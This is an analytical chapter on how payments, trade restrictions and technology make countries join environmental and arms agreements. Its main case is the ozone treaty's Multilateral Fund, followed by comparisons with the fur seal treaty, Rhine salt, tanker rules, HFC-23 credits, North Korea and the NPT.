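Linkage can also be a threat. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that tying trade to restraint produces, at best, a coordination game. Suppose the members of an agreement trade only with each other, and trade with each member is worth 0.5 to a laggard. If restraint costs 4, the laggard gains 3.8 by staying out, before counting lost trade, so the threat works only once eight countries have joined. If restraint costs 1.5, the laggard gains 1.3 and three members are enough.

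Threats save the donors money, but they can leave the laggards worse off than they would be with no agreement. If restraint costs 4, a laggard that complies under threat loses 2 even when all ten countries take part, while one that is paid 3.8 gains 1.8. A laggard facing the threat would therefore have good reason to oppose the trade rule from the start.

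## The ozone treaty's fund for developing countries

Countries that stayed outside the 1987 ozone treaty faced a loss of trade, but the treaty promised developing countries no definite sum of money. India and China did not join at first. In June 1990 the parties agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying with the treaty. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

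### What the 1987 text offered India and China

The ten-year delay for developing countries applied only to those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person per year. This limit was generous for populous countries. China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have raised its use to about 330,000 tons a year, and India, with about 850 million, to about 255,000 tons. Together, these amounts would have equaled roughly half of the world's CFC production at the time, so growth in these two countries could have offset much of the reduction by other countries.

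But a delay only postpones the cost. After ten years both countries would have had to start cutting, just as more of their people could afford refrigerators, and to buy the substitutes, or the right to make them, from a few companies in rich countries. The parties agreed to "facilitate" aid, credits and subsidies for alternative technology, but no government owed any particular amount. In the earlier example, a laggard that loses 1.3 a year from restraint would still lose that much each year from the eleventh year on, without knowing whether anyone would compensate it.

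### What the London amendments added

The London text requires industrialised countries to set up a fund, on top of the aid they already give, that meets "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries. It also requires the parties to take every practicable step to transfer substitutes and related technology on fair and favourable terms.

In another clause, the parties acknowledge that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations will depend on receiving this money and technology. A country that can't comply because they haven't arrived may notify the treaty's secretariat. The parties must then decide what to do, and they can't start non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime. This gave India and China some protection if donors lost interest after the two countries joined.

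The American government opposed a new fund until shortly before the London meeting, partly because it feared the fund would set a precedent for climate negotiations, where the costs could be far larger. The final text says the arrangement does not prejudge what governments do about other environmental problems.

The parties set the first budget at $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more if India and China joined. Even if the United States had paid the full $240 million, that would have been less than 0.01 percent of the $3,575 billion that the EPA expected the country to gain from the treaty. The Fund started on an interim basis in 1991. The London Amendment took effect on 10 August 1992, according to the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*.

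### Who pays and who decides

Every three years the treaty's technical panel estimates what developing countries will need, and the parties then bargain over the budget. In 2023 twelve donors and twelve developing countries did most of the bargaining in private, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023). Donors split the new contributions roughly according to the scale for the regular United Nations budget, which mainly reflects national income. Together they owed $175.2 million a year for 2024 to 2026. A donor may use up to a fifth of its share for projects it runs directly with a developing country.

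A fixed scale of contributions doesn't force countries to pay. In October 2023 Russia objected to a paragraph about outstanding contributions, saying that it, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan regarded payments to the Fund as voluntary. Canada, the United States, the European Union and Japan were unhappy about dropping the paragraph, but the parties deleted it on the last night of the meeting to save the budget agreement.

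An Executive Committee of seven developing countries and seven donors approves the fund's spending. In 2024 the developing countries included India, Ghana and Cuba, and the donors included the United States, Japan and Sweden. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most members of each group, so neither group can set terms or approve money on its own. Developing countries wanted this protection because votes at the World Bank, the obvious alternative, depend largely on financial contributions.

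### How the committee calculates a grant

A government prepares its request with one of four agencies: the World Bank, the UN Development Programme, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) or the UN Industrial Development Organization. The Fund's secretariat checks the figures before the committee sees them. Eligible costs include new equipment, patents and royalties, training, and higher running costs for a limited period. Any savings from the new technology reduce the grant.

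Suppose a foam factory uses 50 tons of a controlled chemical a year. New equipment will cost it $600,000 and training $50,000, and the substitute will add $100,000 to its costs in the first year. The new process saves $50,000 in materials, so the incremental cost is $700,000. If investors from rich countries own 15 percent of the factory, the Fund deducts that share, leaving $595,000, or $11.90 per kilogram of the chemical. The committee also limits the cost per kilogram in many industries. If the limit were $10, the factory would get $500,000 and its owners would have to pay the other $200,000.

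To deter companies from building factories just to be paid for converting them, the Fund doesn't pay to convert CFC-using capacity installed after 25 July 1995. The cut-off is 21 September 2007 for HCFCs and 1 January 2020 for HFCs.

Donors and developing countries still disagree about what counts as a cost of complying. In 2025 donors wanted the estimate for the next budget to cover only the cuts that the treaty requires. Developing countries wanted it to include energy efficiency and the disposal of old refrigerant as well, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* (2025). Countries that use very little of the chemicals also complain that their fixed costs are high for each kilogram they use. If a licensing system and training for technicians cost $300,000, that is $30 per kilogram for a country that uses 10 tons a year and 30 cents for one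 that uses 1,000 tons. *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens, 2026) reports that Cuba raised this problem in July 2026.

### From single factories to national plans

In its early years the Fund mostly paid for converting individual factories. But if one factory gave up 50 tons, another could expand by the same amount, and the country's total use would stay the same. The committee therefore moved towards agreements in which a government promises to keep use in the whole country, or a whole industry, below a yearly limit. The money arrives in instalments, and the committee can withhold or reduce an instalment if independent checks show that the country exceeded its limit.

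The largest of these agreements have been with China. In April 2013, when China made more than 90 percent of the HCFCs produced in developing countries, the committee approved a plan to end its production. The plan offers China up to $385 million by 2030. The first stage provided up to $95 million and in return required China to freeze production in 2013 and cut it by 10 percent by 2015. Producers that take the money have to dismantle their production lines so they can't move the equipment elsewhere or restart it. China also agreed to retire idle plants.

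The Fund estimated in 2013 that the plan would prevent the production of 4.3 million tons of HCFCs. By that estimate, the full grant comes to about 9 cents per kilogram, far less than the chemicals sell for. The estimate includes production that China would have added in later years without the plan, and nobody can check how much that would have been. But even if the plan prevented only a quarter of the estimated total, the grant would come to only about 36 cents per kilogram.

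An earlier agreement, from 1999, gave China $150 million to end CFC production over about ten years. It closed the registered producers but did not prevent other companies from making CFC-11 illegally after 2012, because the instalments had ended by then and inspectors had been checking known plants. The Environmental Investigation Agency believes the case revealed major gaps in the treaty's monitoring and verification.

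Air measurements can detect emissions that factory inspections miss, but many regions have no monitoring station. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties discussed new stations, particularly in developing countries, but could not agree on the terms for host countries. They also failed to explain why the air contains more of the waste gas HFC-23 than countries' reports imply. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they decided to encourage governments to share relevant data voluntarily and to ask the scientific panel for more analysis.

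By 2013 the committee had approved roughly $3 billion of spending, and the Fund credited its projects with ending more than 450,000 tons of yearly production and use, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone. This total can count the same ton twice, once in the country that made it and once in the country that used it. More recently, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat, the committee has approved first-stage plans for limiting HFCs in 91 countries at a total cost of $174.5 million, or about $1.9 million per country.

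### Whether money or trade brought India and China in

The treaty's 1987 text already included trade restrictions. In 1990, parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and the London amendments banned exports to those countries starting in 1993. The treaty also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that had not joined could avoid these restrictions by showing that it was following the treaty's limits.

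Payments and trade measures can work together even when each is too weak alone. In the earlier example, restraint costs the laggard 1.5 and brings it a benefit of 0.2. Suppose donors offer it only 1, because their estimate of its incremental cost omits some real expenses, and staying out would cost it 0.5 in lost trade. Counting the avoided trade loss as a benefit, joining is worth 1.2 to the laggard with the payment alone and 0.7 with the trade measures alone, both less than the cost of 1.5. With both, joining is worth 1.7, so the laggard gains by joining.

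| Terms the laggard faces | What it gains by joining |
|---|---|
| No payment and no loss of trade | −1.3 |
| Loss of trade only | −0.8 |
| Payment only | −0.3 |
| Both | 0.2 |

The trade measure saves the donors 0.3 here, because without it they would have to pay at least 1.3. The payment also removes most of the laggard's reason to resent the trade measure.

Barrett argues that the payments meant developing countries would not lose by joining, while the trade restrictions made it unattractive to stay outside and benefit from what others did. DeSombre gives the money more credit for bringing in the large developing countries, because they held out until donors agreed to pay.

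It is unclear from the dates whether the money or the trade restrictions persuaded India and China to join. Both countries stayed out for the three years that the restrictions existed before the London meeting, which suggests that the threat was not enough for them. But most of the restrictions had not yet taken effect. Both countries joined before the export ban began in 1993, so they may have been responding to the approaching deadline as well as to the money.

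Taiwan is a rare case of trade pressure without payment. It can't join the treaty because it is not a member of the United Nations, and it has no claim on the Fund. It still introduced the treaty's controls when they came into force, to protect its industries from trade barriers. It has since ended its use of CFCs and halons, apart from exempted uses, and cut its use of HCFCs by 90 percent. But Taiwan could bear the cost more easily than India or China because it was richer, and the trade threat was larger because it depended heavily on exports to countries that had joined.

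India and China had big home markets and made their own CFCs, so an import ban could not cut off their supply, though it could hurt their exports, including China's refrigerators. Being shut out in 1993 would have been far more serious for a small country that imported all its CFCs. Most likely, trade restrictions were enough for countries like Taiwan and gave small importers a strong reason to join, while India and China had enough leverage to hold out for payment. In the negotiations, both made financial help and access to technology a condition of joining, which supports this explanation.

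The parties have since also used trade measures to enforce a member's obligations. North Korea repeatedly exceeded its limit on HCFCs, and in November 2025 the parties suspended HCFC trade between it and all other members until it returns to compliance. This was the first time they had suspended such trade with a member.

### The dispute over China's status

China is still eligible for the Fund as a developing country, although its economy has changed greatly since it joined. In 2022, before approving the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, the US Senate voted 96 to 0 for an amendment declaring that China is not a developing country, as Cooling Post's *US seeks to end China's developing country status* reports. The Senate's amendment required the State Department to ask for China to be reclassified.

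At the parties' meeting in Nairobi in October 2023, the United States proposed a draft decision to reclassify China. Reclassification would have ended China's access to the Fund and its slower timetable for cutting HFCs. It would also have made China a large donor, because only the United States had a bigger share of the regular UN budget.

According to UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023), the American delegate pointed out that China had become the world's second-largest economy and the largest producer and consumer of the controlled substances. China replied that its status as a developing country rested on historical responsibility, since its emissions over time were far smaller than developed countries'. It said that a few economic indicators did not make it a developed country, and that every earlier change of status had come at the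 country's own request.

*MOP 35 Highlights* (Kantai, Nyingi and colleagues, 2023) reports that Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau also insisted that countries should nominate themselves. Another delegate warned that many developing countries could be next. Australia and Canada supported discussing the proposal on procedural grounds, and Japan said that the Fund should take account of economic change. The parties put the item in square brackets, which marks it as unresolved, and left it for informal talks. Many delegates expected it to remain unresolved for a long time.

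When only the recipient can end its eligibility, it has little reason to do so, even if it could afford to do without the money. An income threshold in the original treaty would have avoided votes on individual countries, but countries near it would have had reason to dispute how income was measured.

The disagreement can also reduce what donors are willing to pay. A 2023 Senate bill would have withheld the American contribution to the Fund until China lost its developing-country status. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *China's Beneficial Status as Developing Nation in UN Treaties Disadvantages US* supported the bill. But withholding the contribution would also have cut the money available to poorer countries, which had no power to change China's status.

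### A budget that governments renegotiate every three years

The Nairobi meeting also approved the Fund's largest budget, $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Three years later, in Kigali, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. The Ozone Secretariat confirms both this figure and how the parties reached it. The table compares the two budgets in millions of dollars.

| | 2024–2026 | 2027–2029 |
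|---|---|---|
| Technical panel's estimate of need | about 1,000 | 1,230 to 1,692 |
| New contributions | 525.6 | 360 |
| Carried over from earlier years | 428.7 | 335 |
| Expected interest | 10.7 | not listed separately |
| Total budget | 965 | 695 |

The record budget overstated how much new money donors had committed, because 44 percent of it was carried over from the period before it, including contributions that donors still owed. The new budget is 28 percent smaller, and new contributions have fallen by 32 percent. It covers between 41 and 57 percent of the estimated need, whereas the previous budget covered nearly all of it.

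Donors had already complained about the size of the budget. In November 2025 the United States said repeatedly that the last budget had been too high and that the committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it. In July 2026 Australia made a similar complaint, New Zealand said that overestimates caused large sums to be carried over, and the United States called the panel's scenarios "maximalist". The carry-over gives these complaints some support. The parties had asked the committee to commit all $965 million by the end of 2026, yet $335 million, or about a third, was available for the next period.

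Countries may have had useful ways to spend the money that went unspent. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) called the underspending "missed opportunities" to cut emissions. Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon argued in July that developing countries' needs were growing and that the budget should match the panel's estimate.

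Much of the argument was about how to measure the cuts that the Fund should pay for. Suppose a country's official starting level is 100 tons, its next limit is 90 and it actually uses 70. It has to cut 10 tons if cuts are measured from the starting level, but it is already 20 tons below the limit if they are measured from actual use. The panel had calculated from the starting level, as instructed, while Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted it to use actual consumption. But if sales of air conditioners are rising quickly in that country, its use could pass 90 tons within a few years without help.

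The panel also conceded that it had been optimistic in assuming that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it. The parties asked it to review its assumptions and use cost data from past projects. Its revised range, reported in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), was only about 4 percent lower than its May estimate of $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion. Better data therefore explain little of the gap between the estimate and the budget. The rest came from bargaining, in which donors could point to unspent money and pressure on their own finances.

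With a three-year budget, donors can correct an overestimate in the next period and don't have to trust a recipient with a decade's money at once. But recipients carry more risk, because converting an industry often takes longer than three years. Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, asked in Kigali for funding that was adequate and predictable.

Doubt about future payments can raise the price of restraint even before anyone has broken a promise. The laggard in the earlier example needs 1.3 to take part. If it thinks there is only a four-in-five chance that the donors will pay, a promise of 1.3 is worth 1.04 to it, so they would have to promise about 1.63. That is still less than the 2 a year that the laggard's restraint is worth to a single donor, but it cuts the donor's gain from 0.7 to about 0.37.

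It is not yet clear whether the reduced budget will cause countries to miss their targets. Developing countries have to end nearly all HCFC use by 2030, while more of them start cutting HFCs. If the money is too little, a country can invoke the London clause that links its obligations to financial help. The parties would then have to judge whether the country missed its targets because of the shortage of money or its own choices.

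This risk should lessen as more factories convert. The panel expects the funding need to fall to $1.1–1.3 billion in 2030–2032 and $600–700 million in 2033–2035. Where restraint brings new costs every year, the need would not shrink like this, and donors might stop paying or recipients might stop complying each time a new budget was set.

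## The same tools in other agreements

The ozone treaty combined substitutes, payments and trade restrictions, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Other agreements have relied mainly on one of these tools, and in two of those agreements states gave up something they valued far more than refrigerants.

### A share of the seal catch

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific and spend most of the year at sea. By 1911 the islands belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan, but Canadian and Japanese crews also hunted the seals in open water. Hunting at sea was wasteful, because many of the seals killed were pregnant females, and many others that were shot sank or escaped wounded. Crews had little reason to spare a seal, since another crew could kill it. By 1912 the herd on the Pribilof Islands, the main American breeding ground, had fallen to about 216,000.

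Canada had no breeding islands. If hunting at sea stopped, its sealing industry would end and the owners of the islands would get all the skins. *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* (1911) banned hunting at sea and divided the catch on land instead:

| Owner of the islands | Canada's share | Japan's share | American share | Russian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15% | 15% | 70% | – |
| Russia | 15% | 15% | – | 70% |
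| Japan | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% |

The payment came out of the gain from restraint. Suppose hunting at sea has reduced a herd so far that Canadian and Japanese crews each bring home 5,000 skins a year. If the herd recovers and yields 60,000 skins a year on land, a 15 percent share gives each country 9,000 skins without sending out a ship. The owner of the islands keeps the other 42,000.

The herd would take years to recover, so the United States also paid Britain (which signed for Canada) and Japan $200,000 each in advance, to be deducted from their later shares of skins. In any year with a harvest, each would get at least 1,000 American skins. If the United States stopped the harvest, it owed each of them $10,000 a year, unless the herd had fallen below 100,000. In the last ten years of the fifteen-year treaty, Russia and Japan had to kill at least 5 percent of their seals annually, so they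 couldn't withhold their partners' shares by ending the harvest.

Cheating was difficult. Any party's navy could seize a sealing ship outside another party's territorial waters, although only the ship's own country could try the crew. The parties also closed their ports to sealers and refused to import skins without an official mark. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, stresses that there were only four parties and all would lose if open hunting resumed. A threat to end the whole agreement was therefore believable, and a 1957 successor treaty made ending the agreement a formal right.

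The herd had roughly doubled by 1916, according to Herrington's *U.S. participation in conservation of international fishery resources*. NOAA Fisheries, the American fisheries agency, puts the peak at about 2.2 million seals in the 1940s and early 1950s. FAO quotes a 1984 judgment that the seal treaty was the only pre-1970 international conservation agreement that clearly made much difference.

The bargain still depended on what the seals were worth to each party. In October 1940 Japan gave a year's notice that it would leave, arguing that the herd had recovered and that seals were now damaging its fishing industry. Japan was also close to war with the United States, so the damage to fishing may not have been the whole reason. But the larger herd did cause Japan new losses, and the treaty had no provision for raising its share to compensate.

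### Paying France to hold back salt

A downstream country can't threaten to pollute the river in return. From 1931, potash mines in Alsace, in eastern France, dumped their waste salt in the Rhine, and the Netherlands took about 65 percent of its fresh water from the river. The salt spoiled the taste of drinking water, corroded pipes and harmed greenhouse crops. In 1960 the mines accounted for 85 of the 265 kilograms of chloride that crossed the Dutch border every second. France had almost nothing to gain from holding the salt back, and the mines were the second-largest employer in Alsace.

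*International water negotiations under asymmetry* (Dieperink, 2010) describes how the Dutch gave up the principle that the polluter pays and offered to share the cost. In 1972 ministers agreed to keep 60 kilograms of chloride a second out of the Rhine for 100 million francs, or about €15 million. The Netherlands would pay 34 percent, Germany and France 30 percent each, and Switzerland 6 percent.

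The other countries thus offered France 70 percent of the cost. In the earlier inequality, if restraint costs France 100 and brings it no benefit, a payment of 70 leaves it 30 short. France had only diplomatic reasons to cover that shortfall, which soon grew when French officials studied new storage sites and the estimated cost came to about five times the agreed sum.

In 1976 the countries settled on a cheaper method, pumping the waste 1,800 metres underground. The first stage would remove 20 kilograms a second for 132 million francs. The other three governments paid soon after the signing, before France had ratified the agreement. Residents of Alsace feared for their groundwater, and in December 1979 the French government decided not to submit the agreement to parliament. The Netherlands recalled its ambassador and refused to take its money back, which kept France under an obligation.

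France finally ratified in 1985. Then the rock at one site couldn't absorb enough waste, and protesters occupied the other. The payment had gone to the national government, but nobody had offered anything to the people living near the wells, who would have borne the risk.

By this time the payers were also losing interest. France began storing some salt on land in 1987 and asked for 816 million francs to store the rest. *The Chlorides Convention*, the Rhine commission's (ICPR) own account, reports that ministers rejected this second phase of storage in 1988 as too inefficient and costly. Dutch growers had switched to rainwater and hardier crops, and the Dutch minister preferred to spend the money on dealing with more dangerous chemicals.

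A smaller agreement followed in 1991. France would store salt only when the river at the Dutch border was too salty, at a cost of up to 400 million francs. Another 100 million francs would pay to divert salty drainage water inside the Netherlands away from a lake that supplied drinking water. The parties divided the bill as before.

Between 1991 and 1998 France stored an average of only 3.8 kilograms a second. Germany stopped its annual payments in 1995 because France was storing so little, but the Netherlands kept paying in advance and then had to recover the surplus. The two countries disagreed over whether to value the storage at the agreed price of 61.5 francs per ton or at the actual cost, which France put at about 167.5 francs. The tribunal chose the agreed price in 2004, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Rhine Chlorides Arbitration concerning the Auditing of Accounts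 (The Netherlands/France)*. France repaid about €18 million.

The Rhine did become much less salty. The highest reading at the border fell from 305 milligrams per litre in 1992 to 111 in 2007. The storage helped mainly on the worst days. Dieperink attributes most of the long-term decline to milder winters, which meant less salt on the roads, and to lower discharges from other mines and factories, perhaps because of a freeze that the ministers had agreed in 1972.

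### Equipment that a port inspector can see

Oil tankers used to wash out their tanks with sea water and pump the mixture overboard. About 0.4 percent of a cargo sticks to the tank walls, which is 400 tons for an average tanker, and the fleet released a million tons or more of oil each year. States with large shipping industries were reluctant to regulate the practice, and the states whose beaches were polluted could do little about foreign ships.

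*International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) compares two ways of dealing with these discharges under MARPOL, the international treaty on pollution from ships. One is a set of limits on discharges. Within 50 miles of a coast, a ship may leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, it may release no more than 60 litres per mile and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity per voyage. A tanker that carries 100,000 tons may therefore discharge less than 7 of the 400 tons of oil left in its tanks.

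The other set requires equipment. New large tankers needed segregated ballast tanks, which hold only sea water, so that the water never mixes with oil. They also had to wash their cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Older tankers could choose one of the two.

On cost alone, the discharge limits should have worked better than separate tanks. Separate tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, while careful washing could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. But many tankers carried oil that belonged to someone else, so much of the benefit went to the cargo's owner while the operator did the extra work.

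Yet Mitchell found in *Regime Design Matters* that the equipment rules produced "dramatically higher levels of compliance". Both sets of rules applied to the same countries in the same period, and owners had strong economic reasons to break either. The comparison is therefore unusually good evidence that the design of the rules caused the difference in compliance.

An illegal discharge could be proved only if an aircraft or patrol ship found the tanker at the right moment, and in many cases only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute. But any port could inspect a ship for the required tanks whenever it docked, and detain it if they were missing. An owner who wanted to leave out the tanks would also have needed the cooperation of a shipbuilder, a certifying body and an insurer, which prevented most violations.

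Detention also changed owners' incentive to cheat. If a tanker makes ten voyages a year for twenty years, the tanks cost about $265,000 a year, ignoring interest. Saving that much is tempting if the only risk is an occasional fine, but an owner would lose far more if the ship could not enter the main oil ports. A few large importing countries could therefore set the terms for nearly everyone. Most shipping states had objected to the tanks and accepted them largely because the United States was pressing for double hulls, which cost even more.

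The rules did not end deliberate pollution. In the early 2000s, the OECD cited an estimate that ships of all kinds were still illegally releasing roughly 300,000 tons of oil each year, more than eight times what the *Exxon Valdez* spilled in 1989. Separate ballast tanks do not stop ships from discharging oily waste from their engine rooms.

### Cheaper solar power and batteries

Climate change is a malign problem for most countries. Since 2010, the prices of solar panels and lithium-ion batteries have each fallen by roughly 90 percent, which has lowered the cost of restraint more than any climate treaty has directly.

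Barrett cites an estimate that public and private research accounts for 59 percent of the fall in solar costs, economies of scale for 22 percent and production experience for 7 percent. No treaty obliged countries to pay for this. Germany subsidised early buyers at great expense, China built factories on a huge scale, and other countries got cheap panels without sharing the cost. This resembles the earlier research example, where two countries fund a technology and the other eight benefit.

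Governments now find it easier to promise emissions cuts. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from November's UN climate conference, puts expected warming at around 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their current plans. Some projections from before the 2015 Paris Agreement were above 4°C. The draft credits the agreement for this progress but also recognises the large fall in the cost of clean technology, and nobody can fully separate the effects of the two.

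However, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024, partly because energy demand kept growing. If a country needs 100 more units of electricity and solar power supplies 80 of them, its fossil plants have to produce 20 more than before.

Another reason is that new solar farms have to compete with existing power stations. Suppose electricity costs $40 per megawatt-hour from a new solar farm, $70 from a new coal plant and $30 from an old one whose owner has already paid for it. A country will build solar farms instead of new coal plants, but it will keep the old plants running. Solar power also needs storage to replace coal at night, and cheap panels do little to replace fossil fuels in steelworks or aircraft. Solar power has changed the payoff for some uses of fossil fuels and barely changed it for others, much as CFCs disappeared from sprays years before they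 disappeared from refrigerators.

Treaty limits on emissions did no better on their own. Barrett cites a study which found that the Kyoto Protocol cut domestic emissions by 7 percent in countries with targets but had "at best no effect" on emissions worldwide, because production moved elsewhere.

### Loans to close coal plants

Payments could help with the old coal plants. Under Just Energy Transition Partnerships, rich countries offer finance to a coal-dependent country that agrees to move to cleaner power. South Africa secured a promise of $8.5 billion in 2021, and Indonesia and Vietnam secured promises of $20 billion and $15.5 billion in 2022. Senegal, which relies more on oil and gas, agreed to a smaller partnership in 2023.

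Most of this money is in loans, so the side payments are much smaller than the totals. Only about 4 percent of South Africa's original package consisted of grants. A $1 billion loan at 3 percent interest instead of 8 saves the borrower $50 million in the first year, and only that saving counts as a side payment. A government may well find it too small to justify closing a working power station, especially if the country has frequent blackouts or whole towns that depend on coal.

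The donors' promises were also easy to withdraw. In March 2025 the United States left the partnerships with South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam. Other donors remained, but because a closed coal plant is hard to reopen, a government deciding whether to close one now has more reason to ask for the money first.

The shortage extends well beyond these countries. According to the UNFCCC draft, developing countries estimate that their national climate plans will cost $455 billion to $584 billion a year, while donors' joint goal is $300 billion. The ozone fund could pay countries' agreed incremental costs because those costs were small.

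### Credits that made a waste gas valuable

Plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce the waste gas HFC-23. Their owners can burn it cheaply, but have no reason to do so unless someone requires or pays them to. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism let companies in developing countries earn credits for cutting emissions and sell the credits to buyers in rich countries with emissions targets.

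The carbon market set the price of a credit, regardless of what the emissions cut had cost. Under Kyoto's rules, a ton of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide. Suppose a plant produces 30 kilograms of HFC-23 with each ton of refrigerant, and credits sell for €10 per ton of carbon dioxide. Burning the gas earns the plant €3,510 in credits for each ton of refrigerant it makes, so it could sell the refrigerant at a loss and still make a profit overall.

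Michael Wara, a legal scholar cited by Barrett, calculated that plants could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling refrigerant. By his calculations, buyers were on course to spend about €4.7 billion on cuts that would have cost less than €100 million if someone had paid for the equipment directly.

Plants therefore had a reason to make more of the gas, and there is evidence that some did. In 2015, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in *Nature Climate Change* that Russian plants had produced unusually large amounts of waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it under a related Kyoto scheme. The Clean Development Mechanism limited credits to older plants and capped how much HFC-23 they could claim for, but a plant could still gain by producing up to the cap. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013.

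The payment failed because it was far too large and increased with the harm. The technology worked, and buyers and sellers were not rivals. A rule based on incremental cost, like the ozone fund's, would have avoided most of the problem.

### Fuel oil and reactors for North Korea

In all these cases, states gave up money or convenience. A state that gives up a weapon also has to consider what its rivals could do to it afterwards.

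In the early 1990s North Korea was running a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, and was building two larger ones. For its neighbours and the United States, a North Korean bomb was a serious danger. For North Korea, it promised protection from much stronger enemies. Under the Agreed Framework, which it signed with the United States in October 1994, North Korea froze work at Yongbyon and let international inspectors monitor the freeze. In return it was to get:

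- two light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making bomb material, with a target date of 2003
- 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running
- steps towards normal relations, and an American assurance against the threat or use of nuclear weapons

South Korea and Japan agreed to pay for most of the reactors, which were estimated to cost more than $4 billion in total. The United States spent about $400 million, mainly on the oil.

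The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years. The two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for many bombs a year, never operated. But the donors fell far behind on their commitments. Oil often arrived late, normal relations never came, and workers did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002.

That October, American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. Inspectors at Yongbyon could not have seen such a programme, just as inspectors who visited China's registered CFC producers later missed the illegal ones. The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

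The donors paid in instalments, as the earlier analysis recommends, but the agreement still failed. Suppose a government values a weapon at 5 and receives benefits worth 6 for doing without it. If relations worsen and the government now values the weapon at 8, benefits worth 6 are no longer enough. The donors would have to pay more when they trusted the government least, and when much of their own public would see the payment as a reward for threats.

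North Korea could also reverse its restraint almost immediately, because it had kept the reactor and about 8,000 used fuel rods, which inspectors had sealed but not removed. The donors were in effect paying for a temporary freeze. It was still valuable, because Yongbyon made no new plutonium for eight years.

### Civilian nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offers a similar exchange to every country. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Article IV confirms every member's right to civilian nuclear energy and commits members with the technology to help others get it. Unlike the ozone fund, Article IV has no budget or agreed formula for how much help a country should receive.

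About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's offer of civilian nuclear technology probably explains only part of why so many states joined. Many members had no interest in a bomb. Others that could have built one, such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, had American protection, which addressed the reason they might have wanted one. The countries that stayed out mostly faced an armed rival without such a guarantee, which an offer of reactors did not change.

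This kind of payment can also make cheating cheaper. Suppose a weapon is worth 8 to a country but would cost 10 to develop from scratch, so the country has no reason to build it. If foreign training and equipment reduce the cost to 5, the country would gain 3 by building it. Unless the help also brings more than 3 in civilian benefits that donors can withdraw, it makes restraint less attractive than before. Promising AI technology in exchange for restraint could have the same flaw.

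India is the standard example, although it had not signed the treaty. The plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by restricting exports of the most sensitive equipment, which is used to enrich uranium and extract plutonium. Some developing countries then complained that the suppliers were taking back what Article IV had promised, and Iran has long defended its enrichment programme as its right under that article.

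The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially when they also faced military threats. The link may not be entirely causal, because governments that already wanted a weapon may have sought such agreements for that reason. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that civilian help reliably leads to restraint.

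### Comparing the cases

| Case | Mechanism | Size of payment or cost change | Rivalry over the thing given up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals | Share of the catch | 15% of American and 15% of Russian skins to each of Canada and Japan | Commercial | Herd recovered; Japan left in 1941 |
| Rhine salt | Cash | 70% of the agreed cost | Little | 3.8 kg a second stored in 1991–98; the 1972 plan was 60 |
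| Oil tankers | Required equipment | $5 million more per ship | Commercial | Far better compliance than with discharge limits |
| Solar and batteries | Cheaper substitute | Prices down about 90% | Commercial | Rapid adoption, but record fossil emissions in 2024 |
| Coal partnerships | Mostly loans | $8.5–20 billion in the three largest | Little | United States left three of them in 2025 |
| HFC-23 | Carbon credits | More than 45 times the cost | Little | Plants burned the gas but could gain by making more |
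| North Korea | Oil and reactors | 500,000 tons of oil a year; reactors never finished | Military | Eight-year freeze, then a nuclear test |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Civilian technology | No fixed amount | Military for some members | Most states hold back; several with armed rivals did not |

Hostile governments can still strike a bargain. Russia and Japan had fought a major war only six years before they signed the seal treaty. France and the Netherlands were close partners, yet their agreement on salt went badly for decades. Success depends more on whether the concession would change the balance of power between the parties. Having fewer sealskins did not leave Japan vulnerable to Russia, so a share of the catch could fully make up for the loss.

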